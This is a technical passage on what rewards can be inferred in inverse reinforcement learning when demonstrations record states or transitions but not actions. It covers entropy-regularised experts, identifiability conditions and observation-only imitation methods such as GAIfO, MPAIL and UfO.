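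The union always contains the all-zero reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers an expert who gives positive probability to every optimal action. Under that assumption, a driver who never takes c must strictly prefer going to state 1, so the inequality that defines the union becomes strict and excludes the all-zero reward. The assumption does not narrow down the driver's choice between a and b.

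### What non-convexity does to linear programming

When the demonstrations record actions, one can search the consistent set by linear programming. Kim and colleagues take the reward r and a function v of states as unknowns and impose the duality conditions v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every s and a, and (1−γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) = Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a). The last sum is linear in r because the occupancy d_E is known. When the demonstrations omit actions, the occupancy d is unknown too, so the sum contains products of unknowns and the problem is no longer a linear programme.

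Testing whether a given reward is consistent is still easy. One linear programme finds the highest return over the whole polytope, another finds the highest return over the slice, and the reward is consistent if the two are equal. Searching for a reward, such as the one that best separates the expert from a poor policy, is harder. There are three ways to do it, and each has a drawback.

Solving a separate linear programme for each corner of the slice and keeping the best answer is exact, but the grid path above would require 8,192 programmes. Another method adds a yes-or-no variable for each state and action to record whether the action is optimal there, and requires the unknown policy to use only actions marked yes. If the rewards are bounded, this gives a single mixed-integer linear programme. Good solvers exist for such programmes, but their running time can grow exponentially.

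One can also fill in the missing actions with a guess and run the ordinary linear programme, but the result depends heavily on the guess. If one assumes that the driver splits trips evenly between a and b, the programme admits only rewards with r(0,a) = r(0,b), which excludes (1, 0, 0.6), (0, 1, 0.6) and almost everything else in the union. Guessing a corner, such as "always a", keeps half of the union.

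### An entropy-regularised expert whose actions are on record

The action probabilities of an entropy-regularised expert carry more information than the single choice of an optimal expert. Cao and colleagues describe exactly how much, in their Theorem 1. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of states. Exactly one reward makes π the expert's policy and v its value function:

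r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), with the sum over all s'.

The formula comes from the softmax, which one can write as λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and solving for r gives the right side, with V in place of v. It remains to show that the value function of this reward really is v. Let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the reward into the equation for V gives

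exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s'|s,a) g(s')).

At the state where g is smallest, the right side is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Because γ is less than 1, min g cannot be negative. By the same argument at the state where g is largest, max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

The consistent rewards thus form a family with one free number per state. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. There are |S||A| reward values, and the policy supplies |S|(|A|−1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, which leaves |S| free. This is the freedom of potential shaping, with Φ = −v. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with the same result in 2002 for the dynamic discrete choice models used in economics. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan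 and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the source of this freedom with the example of someone who moves from A to B, either because they like B or because they dislike A.

In the running example the three free numbers are v(0), v(1) and v(2), and there are five rewards, so the record imposes two equations:

r(0,a) − r(0,b) = λ log(π(a|0)/π(b|0)),
r(0,a) + r(1)/2 − r(0,c) − r(2)/2 = λ log(π(a|0)/π(c|0)).

### What is lost without the actions

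A record of states gives only p, so the two equations above collapse into one:

λ log(exp(r(0,a)/λ) + exp(r(0,b)/λ)) + r(1)/2 − r(0,c) − r(2)/2 = λ log(p/(1−p)).

Four of the five dimensions are now free instead of three. The equation resembles the condition for an optimal expert, because λ log(exp(x/λ) + exp(y/λ)) is a smooth version of max(x, y) and approaches it as λ shrinks to zero. The equation determines how attractive the trip to state 1 is compared with the trip to state 2, but not how that attraction divides between the two roads to state 1. With λ = 1 and p = 0.8, two drivers with different rewards can produce the same state records. A driver who takes a and b equally often has r(0,a) = r(0,b), while a driver who takes a with probability 0.79 and b with probability 0.01 has r(0,a) higher than r(0,b) by 4.4.

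This set is also not convex, though it comes closer. With λ = 1 and r(1) = r(2) = 0, the triples (1, 0, −0.073) and (0, 1, −0.073) both give p = 0.8, but their midpoint gives p = 0.78.

The count for a general environment follows from two facts. The slice of policies that fit a record of pairs has |A| − rank(Pₛ) dimensions at each state, where the rows of Pₛ are the actions' transition probabilities. Each policy in the slice has its own family of rewards with |S| free numbers, and no reward belongs to two policies. If the expert can reach every state, the consistent set therefore has dimension

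|S| + Σₛ (|A| − rank(Pₛ)).

The record supplies rank(Pₛ) − 1 equations at each state. An action whose next-state distribution is a mixture of the other actions' distributions adds an unknown reward but no equation. When the rows of every Pₛ are linearly independent, the consistent set is no larger than it would be with recorded actions. In the grid with 11 copies of each move, an interior cell has 44 actions but only four possible next cells. Recorded actions leave one free number per interior cell, while a record of transitions alone leaves 41.

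A record of single states gives still fewer equations, at most |S| − 1 for |S||A| unknowns, because the state occupancy ρ has |S| entries that sum to 1. This leaves a fraction of more than 1 − 1/|A| of the dimensions free, compared with 1/|A| when the record includes actions. With ten actions per state, these fractions are more than nine tenths and one tenth.

| What the record contains | Free dimensions in the running example (5 rewards) | Free dimensions in the ring with a uniform start (6 rewards) |
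|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs of successive states | 4 | 3 |
| Single states | 4 | 4 |

In the running example, ρ supplies only one equation, although three states would allow two, because the driver spends 2/3 of the discounted time in state 0 under every policy. In the ring, the two actions in each state lead to different next states, so recording pairs of consecutive states loses no equations, while recording only single states loses one.

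Rewards that also depend on the next state are even less constrained. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when actions are recorded, an entropy-regularised policy determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, which can change the rewards for individual next states but preserves the expected reward of each state and action. Under fixed dynamics, missing actions add the same Σₛ (|A| − rank(Pₛ)) dimensions to this ambiguity.

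### Recent methods for estimating or narrowing the set

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work. The first can ignore the ambiguity because every consistent reward behaves like the true one in the intended application. The second looks for conditions under which the ambiguity does no harm, and the third estimates the consistent set. The methods from 2025 and 2026 below estimate the set, grade its members or narrow it. They all assume recorded actions, but losing the actions would harm some methods more than others.

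Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show that one cannot estimate the consistent set efficiently when the state space is large, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They instead measure how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward, rather than classifying the reward as consistent or not. In a small environment, their algorithm estimates this shortfall for every reward with a number of exploratory episodes that grows about as H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length, ε is the accuracy and δ is the probability of failure.

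Losing the actions affects the graded question less than it affects the set. The expert's return can no longer be computed, but replacing it with the highest return in the slice gives a lower bound on the shortfall. For the midpoint reward (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), the bound is 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.07. The bound is zero exactly when the reward is in the union.

Kim and colleagues narrow the set by combining several imperfect demonstrators. They assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the optimum. Each limit adds a linear constraint, and the consistent set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell short of the best return under the learned reward by 0.389. With 20 demonstrators the shortfall was 0.043, while that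 of a maximum-entropy baseline stayed near 0.55.

Kim and colleagues estimate the occupancies in these constraints by counting state-action pairs. Without recorded actions, each demonstrator would generally contribute a union of regions instead of one linear constraint, and the number of regions would multiply with each added demonstrator. The problem is mild in their grid because, away from the edges, the five actions almost always lead to five different cells, so a record of successive states would reveal nearly all the actions.

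Another way to narrow the set is to watch the same expert under different dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which dynamics the expert demonstrates in. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics under which the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The loss from using the learned reward falls about as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however many dynamics are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines.

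Villin and colleagues assume an entropy-regularised expert with a known λ and a reward that is linear in known features of states and actions. Their algorithm takes only the average of these features from the demonstrations. If the features describe only states, this average can be computed without recorded actions, but then the reward cannot depend on actions.

A second record under different dynamics can recover some of the information lost when actions are not recorded. Suppose roadworks divert road b so that it leads to state 2. The share of trips to state 1 is now the probability of a alone, which gives a new equation that groups b with c. Together, the two records of states leave three of the five dimensions free, the same number as one record with actions. Two records with actions would leave two free.

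Prior assumptions can also narrow the set. Shehab and colleagues study tasks of fixed length whose reward may change over time, which gives one free number for each state at each time step. They look either for the reward that changes least often, which their algorithm finds in polynomial time, or for one that combines as few features as possible. Both searches rely on Theorem 1, which describes the consistent set as the solutions to a system of linear equations whose constants are the logarithms of the action probabilities. If the demonstrations record only states, we know only sums of those probabilities, weighted by the dynamics, and the equations are no longer linear.

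Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the average of the consistent set. They show that a common prior, which draws each reward uniformly between −1 and 1, makes some policies more probable than others. Their own prior bounds the value of each state and the disadvantage of each suboptimal action, and it makes all deterministic policies equally probable. Up to scale, the average under this prior for an optimal expert is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the others. For an entropy-regularised expert it is log π(a|s), which is the member of Cao and colleagues' family with v = 0. They prove that a policy optimal for this average is also optimal for the expert's true reward in the original environment.

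That guarantee can fail for a union. For example, an agent with 11 buttons starts in state X or state Y with equal probability and is recorded as never leaving its starting state. In X, ten buttons keep it in place and one moves it to Y. In Y, one button keeps it in place and ten move it to X. The union has ten equally probable pieces, one for each button the agent may have pressed in X. The average reward over these pieces is 0.1 for each of those ten buttons, 0 for the button that moves to Y, and 1 for staying in Y. With γ = 1/2, staying in X is worth 0.2 and moving to Y and staying there is worth 1, so an agent that follows the averaged reward leaves X immediately.

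## What a record of states reveals about a reward on states

Much of the ambiguity so far arises because the reward may depend on actions, which the record omits. If the reward depends only on the state, the normalised return of a policy is Σ ρ(s) r(s). All the policies in a slice share the same ρ, so they earn the same return. In the running example that return is (2r(0) + p r(1) + (1−p) r(2))/3, regardless of how trips are split between roads a and b.

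### A convex set for an exactly optimal expert

Let ρ_E be the expert's state occupancy, and call a state occupancy attainable if some policy produces it. A state-only reward is consistent with an exactly optimal expert if

Σ ρ_E(s) r(s) ≥ Σ ρ(s) r(s) for every attainable ρ.

Each attainable ρ contributes one linear inequality with no constant term, so the consistent rewards form a convex cone. The sum of two consistent rewards is therefore consistent, and so is any positive multiple of a consistent reward. If the driver always goes to state 1, the cone contains the rewards with r(1) ≥ r(2). If the driver visits both states, r(1) must equal r(2).

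Recording the actions would not shrink this cone. If the driver always takes a, recording actions adds only the requirement that a is at least as good as b, and that requirement always holds when every action in state 0 earns r(0).

Linear programming also works again. The duality conditions from the first section are linear in the unknowns r and v, because ρ_E is known from the record and the split among actions no longer matters. One programme is now enough for the grid path, which needed 8,192 when rewards could depend on actions.

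Ng and Russell studied this case in 2000, with a finite environment, a deterministic optimal expert and a reward on states. Their characterisation uses the expert's actions. Let P_E be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The expert's policy is optimal in every state if and only if, for every action a,

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 in every component.

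The vector (I − γP_E)⁻¹ r lists the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's next state to be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action. The condition depends on the expert's actions only through P_E, which can be computed from a record of successive states as x(s,s')/ρ(s) for every state s the expert visits. In the running example, the condition for c is v(1) ≥ v(2), which again gives r(1) ≥ r(2).

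The cone can be very thin. In the ring of three states, an agent that always moves clockwise is optimal only if v(1) ≥ v(2), v(2) ≥ v(0) and v(0) ≥ v(1). All three values must then be equal, so the reward must be the same in every state.

### State occupancy determines an entropy-regularised expert's policy

If an entropy-regularised expert's reward depends only on the state, and we know the dynamics, the starting distribution and γ, then ρ_E determines the expert's whole policy.

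The proof uses the causal entropy of a policy, which is the average entropy of its choices, weighted by the time it spends in each state:

C(d) = −Σ d(s,a) log(d(s,a)/ρ(s)), with the sum over all s and a.

The expert's state-action occupancy d_E maximises Σ ρ(s) r(s) + λ C(d) over the occupancy polytope, where ρ is the state occupancy of d and C is causal entropy. All occupancies with the expert's state occupancy ρ_E have the same expected reward, so d_E must have the highest causal entropy among them. With ρ fixed, C is strictly concave in d, so d_E is the only maximiser. Dividing d_E by ρ_E gives the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

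One can compute this maximum by convex optimisation without knowing the reward or λ. In the running example with p = 0.8, the most random policy takes a and b with probability 0.4 each and c with probability 0.2. The softmax then gives (r(1) − r(2))/2 = λ ln(0.4/0.2), so

r(1) − r(2) = 2λ ln 2,

which is about 1.39 when λ = 1. A record that included the actions would show the same three probabilities and lead to the same equation. Either way, two of the three dimensions of the reward stay free.

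Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, arrive at a related result by a different route. They look for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, and they weight the log probability of the action at step t by γᵗ. With λ = 1 and a state-only reward, the log probability of taking a in s is r(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s). When one adds these terms over the expert's trajectories, each V cancels against the one before it, apart from the value of the starting state. What remains is

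L(r) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ)] − Σ μ(s) V(s),

where the expectation is over the expert's trajectories. The actions have dropped out, so the same algorithm runs on states alone. Their Lemma 3 expresses the same objective as a gap between two values under r, that of the best policy and that of the expert, with the entropy bonus included in both.

The lemma does not show whether the fitted policy is the expert's, but the entropy argument does. The derivative of L with respect to r(s) is proportional to ρ_E(s) − ρ(s), where ρ is the state occupancy of the best policy for r. The two occupancies are equal at the maximum, and the fitted policy is then the most random one with occupancy ρ_E. If the expert's reward depends only on the state, that policy is the expert's.

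If the expert's reward also depends on actions, the fit still gives the most random policy that matches the recorded states, and the gap in Lemma 3 is the discounted sum of the expert's shortfall in causal entropy at each step. For example, the driver who chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.95 per choice, compared with 1.05 for the fitted policy. The discounted number of choices is 4/3, so the gap is 0.14. Measuring the gap requires recorded actions.

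The results above assume an unlimited record. With deterministic dynamics, actions add nothing to a short record either, because the log probability of an action then depends only on the current and next state. With random dynamics, recording actions does help when the record is short. For example, "left" and "right" might each go the intended way nine times in ten, with the expert choosing each half the time. Estimating that share from the movements then takes about 56 percent more visits than estimating it from recorded actions.

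### State occupancy cannot test the assumption

These results assume that the reward depends only on the state, and a record of single states cannot check this. In the running example the reward

r(1) − r(2) = 2λ ln(p/(2(1−p)))

reproduces any p strictly between 0 and 1. Even if the driver strongly prefers a to b, someone who assumes a state-only reward will infer an even split between them, and nothing in the log will contradict it.

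The same is true in every environment. If ρ is attainable and not on the boundary of the attainable set, some state-only reward explains it exactly. The most random policy that produces ρ solves a concave maximisation with one constraint for each state, and because ρ is off the boundary, each constraint has a finite Lagrange multiplier. With these multipliers as the reward and λ = 1, the same policy maximises reward plus entropy over the whole polytope. Zeng and colleagues prove the underlying duality for rewards that are linear in features, and here the features are indicators of the individual states.

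A close match between the learner's state occupancy and the expert's shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not evidence that the expert was indifferent among actions.

Pairs of successive states can sometimes rule out every state-only reward. In the ring, uniform state occupancy is consistent with any probability q of moving clockwise. But the only state-only rewards that produce uniform occupancy are constant, and under a constant reward q = 1/2. If the pairs show q = 0.9, no state-only reward fits.

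Cao and colleagues give the general condition in their Theorem 5. Pick any reference action a₀. Some state-only reward explains a policy π if and only if some function v satisfies

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀)) v(s') for every s and a, with the sum over all s'.

This is usually a demanding system, because it has one unknown per state and an equation for every state and every action other than a₀. In the ring, let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of moving clockwise in the three states. The equation for state 0 is λ log(q₀/(1−q₀)) = γ(v(1) − v(2)), and the others follow the same pattern. The right sides add up to zero, so a state-only reward requires

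q₀q₁q₂ = (1−q₀)(1−q₁)(1−q₂).

An agent can favour clockwise moves in one or two of the states because it likes where they lead, but not in all three.

How much we can test with the pairs depends on the environment. They give rank(Pₛ) − 1 equations at each state, while a state-only reward has at most |S| − 1 numbers that affect behaviour. The ring has three equations for two numbers, which leaves one restriction to test. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves, in which a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, has 296 equations for 99 numbers. The running example has one equation for one number, so the pairs leave nothing to test. With recorded actions, we could at least test whether the driver takes a and b equally often.

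Passing the test shows only that a state-only reward is sufficient to explain the record. Suppose the driver is indifferent between states 1 and 2 but pays a toll of λ ln 2 on road c. This driver takes a and b with probability 0.4 each and c with probability 0.2. A driver who pays no toll and for whom r(1) − r(2) = 2λ ln 2 chooses roads with the same probabilities. We cannot tell the two drivers apart even from a record that includes actions, but they may behave differently if the roads change.

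When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest solving the system by least squares. The resulting v gives a reward on states and actions that depends on the action as little as possible in the least-squares sense.

### When the record fixes the reward up to a constant

Even when the assumption is true, the policy may not determine the reward. Suppose two state-only rewards r and r' lead to the same policy, and let w be the difference between their value functions. The formula for consistent rewards in Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives

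r'(s) − r(s) = w(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s') for every action a.

This is potential shaping with Φ = −w. The left side does not depend on a, so the right side cannot either. Shaping normally turns a reward on states into one that depends on actions. It goes undetected here only if, in each state, every action leads to the same expected value of w.

Constant functions always pass that test, and they only add a constant to the reward. Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues shows that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if no other function passes. In matrix terms, this condition means that constant vectors are the only vectors that every matrix P_a − P_a₀ sends to zero.

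In the running example, only state 0 offers a choice, and its actions lead to states 1 and 2, so the condition is w(1) = w(2), and w(0) is free. Adding 1 to r(0) and subtracting 2 from both r(1) and r(2) therefore leaves behaviour unchanged, because the loss of 2 at the next state, halved by discounting, cancels the extra 1 at state 0. The driver's choices cannot reveal r(0) because they don't affect how often state 0 comes up.

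If the driver also has a fourth action, which stays in state 0, the condition becomes w(0) = w(1) = w(2), and the reward is fixed up to a constant. We can now infer r(0) relative to the other rewards from how often the driver chooses to stay in state 0. Suppose λ = 1 and the record shows that state 0 is followed by itself 25 percent of the time, by state 1 60 percent and by state 2 15 percent. The driver must then take a and b with probability 0.3 each, and solving the softmax equations gives r(1) − r(2) = 1.39, as before, and r(1) − r(0) = 1.75.

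Fu and colleagues first stated a condition of this kind. They call two states linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Their condition, decomposability, is that all states are linked. In the running example, states 1 and 2 are linked because they share the predecessor 0, but state 0 is not linked to either because its predecessors lead only to it. They note that if all states in an environment can reach one another, adding a self-transition to every state satisfies the condition. In the running example, adding one at state 0 is enough.

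Cao and colleagues object that the definition leaves the role of actions vague and that, on some readings, the condition is too weak. Their counterexample is an environment with one action that can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward.

In their proof, Fu and colleagues correctly derive that the expected value of w over next states must be the same for every action. They then conclude that w must be equal at all the possible next states, which does not follow when actions have random outcomes. The argument can fail with more than one action too. Suppose that from each of three states, action u leads to state 1, and action v leads to state 0 or state 2 with equal probability. All states are linked, but the condition on w is only that w(1) is the average of w(0) and w(2). Adding 1 to r(0) and subtracting 1 from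 r(2) does not change the agent's behavior, because the agent can reach those states only through action v, which makes them equally likely.

| Environment (three states each) | Are all states linked? | Free dimensions of a state-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | no | 2 |
| Running example with an action that stays in state 0 | yes | 1 |
| Ring | yes | 1 |
| Action u to state 1, action v to state 0 or 2 at random | yes | 2 |

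The one dimension that always remains is the constant.

Corollary 4 of Cao and colleagues corrects the condition. They assume either that the dynamics are deterministic or that, in every state, rank(Pₛ) equals the number of possible next states, so that the actions can separate all the outcomes. Under either assumption, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. They rename the condition reward-decomposability. Fu and colleagues' result that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant assumes deterministic dynamics, so this objection does not affect it.

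The rank condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where every action in state 0 earned a reward of 1 and all other rewards were 0. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. If most next states are possible, four actions cannot separate them, so Corollary 4 does not apply. Corollary 3 still applies, because the matrices P_a − P_a₀ give 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and for randomly drawn dynamics only constants will satisfy them all.

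### Fixed deadlines and known features

Restricting the reward to states can shrink the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Requiring a reward r(s,a) to stay the same throughout a task with a fixed deadline can also shrink it. The expert's policy then changes as the deadline approaches, and every time step gives new equations for the same unknown reward values.

*Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for deterministic dynamics. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics and to a known reward at the deadline. Their result requires that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions produce as many linearly independent lists of discounted visits as there are states.

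The running example fails the first requirement because the driver is in state 0 at every even step and never at an odd one. With the action that stays in state 0, two steps are enough. The second step is the last, so the driver's choices in state 0 reveal the differences between the immediate rewards of the four actions. Subtracting these from the differences revealed at the first step leaves the differences between the values of the three states. This method requires a record of the actions, because a and b are indistinguishable at both steps if only states are recorded.

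*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate whether a policy determines the reward up to a constant. The method combines the softmax equations for all time steps into one linear system whose unknowns are the reward and the values. Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by the reward part of a vector in the system's kernel. If these reward parts form a one-dimensional space, the reward is fixed up to a constant. This calculation takes polynomial time, whereas checking Cao and colleagues' condition directly means going through a number of action sequences that grows exponentially with the deadline.

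They applied the test to a 5 × 5 grid with four moves and a deadline of 15 steps. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell or stayed in place. The reward was determined up to a constant from any starting cell. When they made staying in place impossible, the reward was no longer determined up to a constant, probably for the same reason that r(0) is free in the running example. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, an agent that must move lands on the opposite colour at every step, so it cannot choose how much time to spend on each colour.

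Kim, Garg and colleagues also define a weaker notion of identifiability, which Shehab and colleagues include in their framework. An environment is weakly identifiable if, for any two rewards with the same optimal policy, the total rewards differ by the same constant on every trajectory from a given start. In the running example, any two state-only rewards that explain the same policy meet this condition, so leaving r(0) free does no harm as long as the roads don't change.

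Shehab and colleagues' framework also handles rewards that are combinations of known features, by intersecting the set of rewards that fit the policy with the space that the features span. State-only rewards are the special case with one feature for each state. In that case the space contains the constant rewards, so an added constant remains undetermined. If the designer also knows that r(0) = 0, this rules out nonzero constant rewards and can make the reward unique. In the example with the action that stays in state 0, it gives r(1) = 1.75 and r(2) = 0.36.

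### Averaging the rewards that remain

When several rewards are consistent with a record, one must still choose a reward to optimise. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the policy with the smallest average shortfall over all the consistent rewards. Because the return is linear in the reward, this policy is optimal for the average of those rewards, for any weighting of the rewards and any new dynamics.

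When the reward depends on unrecorded actions, averaging the rewards consistent with the record can fail badly, as the agent with 11 buttons showed, because the set of consistent rewards may not be convex and the average can lie outside it. If the reward depends only on states and the expert is exactly optimal, this set is convex, so the average is also consistent and makes the expert's behaviour optimal in the original environment. For example, if the driver always goes to state 1 and the prior draws each reward uniformly between −1 and 1, the average is r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1/3 and r(2) = −1/3.

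For an entropy-regularised expert, the rewards consistent with the record are the solutions of a set of linear equations, so they also form a convex set. With p = 0.8, λ = 1 and the same prior, their average is r(0) = 0, r(1) = ln 2 and r(2) = −ln 2. In both cases r(0) stays at the prior's average, because the record gives no information about it.

The bounds of the prior matter more in the second case. Rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so they can explain only values of p between about 0.42 and 0.84. If a driver's p were 0.9, no rewards within the bounds would fit, so there would be none to average.

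Lazzati and Metelli's simple formulas for the average require recorded actions. For state-only rewards, one would generally have to estimate the average by sampling, for example with the Markov chain Monte Carlo methods used in earlier Bayesian work.

Lazzati and Metelli show that the uniform prior still favors some policies when rewards depend only on the state. In their example, there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or switch. Always switching and always staying are each optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero. The other two policies go to one particular state and remain there, and each is optimal with probability 1/2.

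Lazzati and Metelli's own prior avoids this bias for rewards on states and actions, but no continuous prior on state-only rewards can make all four policies equally probable here. An agent that cares only about which state it is in has no reason to keep switching unless the two states have exactly equal rewards, and a continuous prior gives that case probability zero. The unequal weights therefore come from the assumption that rewards depend only on the state.

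## Algorithms that match state or transition occupancy

The results so far assume that the expert's occupancy and the dynamics are known. In practice, an algorithm has a finite record of the expert's states and, usually, a simulator in which it can act without knowing the transition probabilities. The algorithms below use these to find a policy whose state occupancy ρ or transition occupancy x is close to the expert's. Only some of them also return a reward that can be used to train a new policy from scratch.

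### GAIfO step by step

GAIfO takes pairs of successive states from the expert and must be able to act in the environment. Torabi and colleagues derive it from an inverse problem on transitions. They look for a cost c(s,s') that makes the expert as cheap as possible compared with every other policy, with a penalty that stops the cost from growing without limit. For one choice of penalty, finding the cost is equivalent to training a classifier D. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, restate the resulting problem, which is

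min over π, max over D: Σ x_E(s,s') log D(s,s') + Σ x(s,s') log(1 − D(s,s')) − λH(π).

Here D(s,s') is the probability that the classifier gives to the transition having come from the expert, and H(π) is the entropy of the learner's choices. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts with its current policy and stores the transitions.
2. The classifier takes a few gradient steps towards telling these transitions from the expert's.
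3. Each stored transition gets a reward, which is higher the more the classifier attributes the transition to the expert.
4. A reinforcement learning method improves the policy a little on these rewards.

For a fixed learner the best classifier is D = x_E/(x_E + x), so its log odds are

r(s,s') = log(D/(1−D)) = log(x_E(s,s')/x(s,s')).

Burnwal and colleagues give the same formula for state-action pairs. Using these log odds as the reward r reduces KL(x‖x_E). If a small policy change alters x by Δx, the entries of Δx sum to zero, so KL(x‖x_E) changes by Σ Δx log(x/x_E) = −Σ Δx r to first order. A small step that raises the return therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. GAIfO's reward, −log(1−D), is also an increasing function of x_E/x and corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

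### Why the final classifier is not a reward to keep

Suppose the expert in the running example goes to state 1 with probability 0.8, and the learner starts by choosing uniformly, so p = 2/3. The best classifier then gives log odds of log(0.8/0.667) = 0.18 to the transitions into and out of state 1, and −0.51 to those into and out of state 2. If we kept these rewards fixed and fully optimised the policy without an entropy bonus, the learner would always go to state 1. GAIfO avoids this by changing the policy only a little before it updates the classifier. If the learner overshoots to p = 0.9, the two rewards become −0.12 and 0.69, which moves p back towards 0.8.

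At p = 0.8 the classifier gives every transition a probability of 1/2 and every reward is zero. Ni and colleagues make the same point about adversarial methods in general. A new agent trained with this final classifier gets no information about where to go, because the expert's behaviour is stored in the policy and not in the reward.

The form of the reward still matters when episodes can end early. GAIfO's reward, −log(1−D), settles at a positive value, ln 2 per step, so the agent learns to prolong episodes. This is the right behaviour in balancing tasks, even though a constant reward carries no information from the demonstrations. Han and colleagues suspect that a built-in reward bias helped one of their baselines on a cart-pole task.

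With an entropy term (λ > 0), however, the learner does not match the expert exactly, and the remaining mismatch gives some information about the reward. With the log odds as the reward and λ = 0.1, the learner in the running example settles at p = 0.793, where the classifier's log odds for state 1 and state 2 differ by 0.04. A new agent with the same λ that optimised this reward exactly would also choose p = 0.793. But a classifier would need a lot of data to estimate such a small difference, and the difference shrinks as λ decreases.

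GAIfO also has trouble at the start of training, when the learner rarely goes where the expert went. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that the classifier can then separate the learner's data from the expert's almost perfectly, so it provides almost no gradient, while a KL term may be undefined. They survey methods that replace the divergence with the cost of moving the learner's distribution onto the expert's, which still measures how far apart the two are. These methods depend on choosing a sensible distance between states.

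### Adversarial methods from 2025 and 2026

Han and colleagues keep GAIfO's classifier but replace the policy network with a planner. Their method, MPAIL, uses the expert's states and a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. At each step it samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores the predicted paths with the classifier's log odds. A learned value function accounts for what happens after the plan ends. The planner gives more weight to sequences with higher scores, fits a Gaussian to the weighted sequences, and carries out the first action.

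In a simulated driving task, MPAIL reached the best return with less than half the interactions that the GAIL baseline needed. The baseline classifies pairs of states, so it is effectively GAIfO. In a separate test, Han and colleagues trained both methods on four expert trajectories and started the cars anywhere in a 40 × 40 metre square, mostly far from the expert's path. MPAIL's planner reached the goal from many more places than the baseline's policy network.

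Han and colleagues then recorded one trajectory of a small real car, trained each method in simulation and ran the result on the car. The trajectory contained positions and velocities relative to the car's body, so determining the direction of travel required a pair of states. The table gives averages over each method's best five laps.

| Method | Mean distance from the expert's path (m) | Maximum distance (m) | Speed (m/s; expert 1.0) |
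|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL on pairs of states, policy network | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| The same learned reward, used by a planner | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| MPAIL | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the planner did better with GAIL's reward than GAIL's own policy did. GAIL had not reliably matched the expert even in training, so its classifier could still distinguish GAIL's policy from the expert's. The result therefore need not contradict the argument against keeping the classifier. MPAIL's learned costs on the real data ranged only from −0.022 to −0.018, compared with −3 to 3 in the simulated benchmarks. Han and colleagues attribute the narrow range to ambiguity in the partial record, but one would also expect a range this narrow from a learner that nearly matches the expert.

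UfO, the method in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026), uses a classifier only in a short final stage. It first trains two networks in turn. One learns from the learner's own experience to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The other is the policy, which learns to choose actions for which the first network predicts the expert's next state. The final stage is ten rounds of adversarial training. UfO returns a policy, a dynamics model and a classifier, but no reward.

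The method was compared with GAIfO and three newer methods. CILO infers the missing actions and imitates them, OPOLO reuses the learner's past experience, and MAHALO learns from a fixed dataset. Each score below is an average over 10,000 test episodes, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Method | Inverted pendulum | Hopper | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
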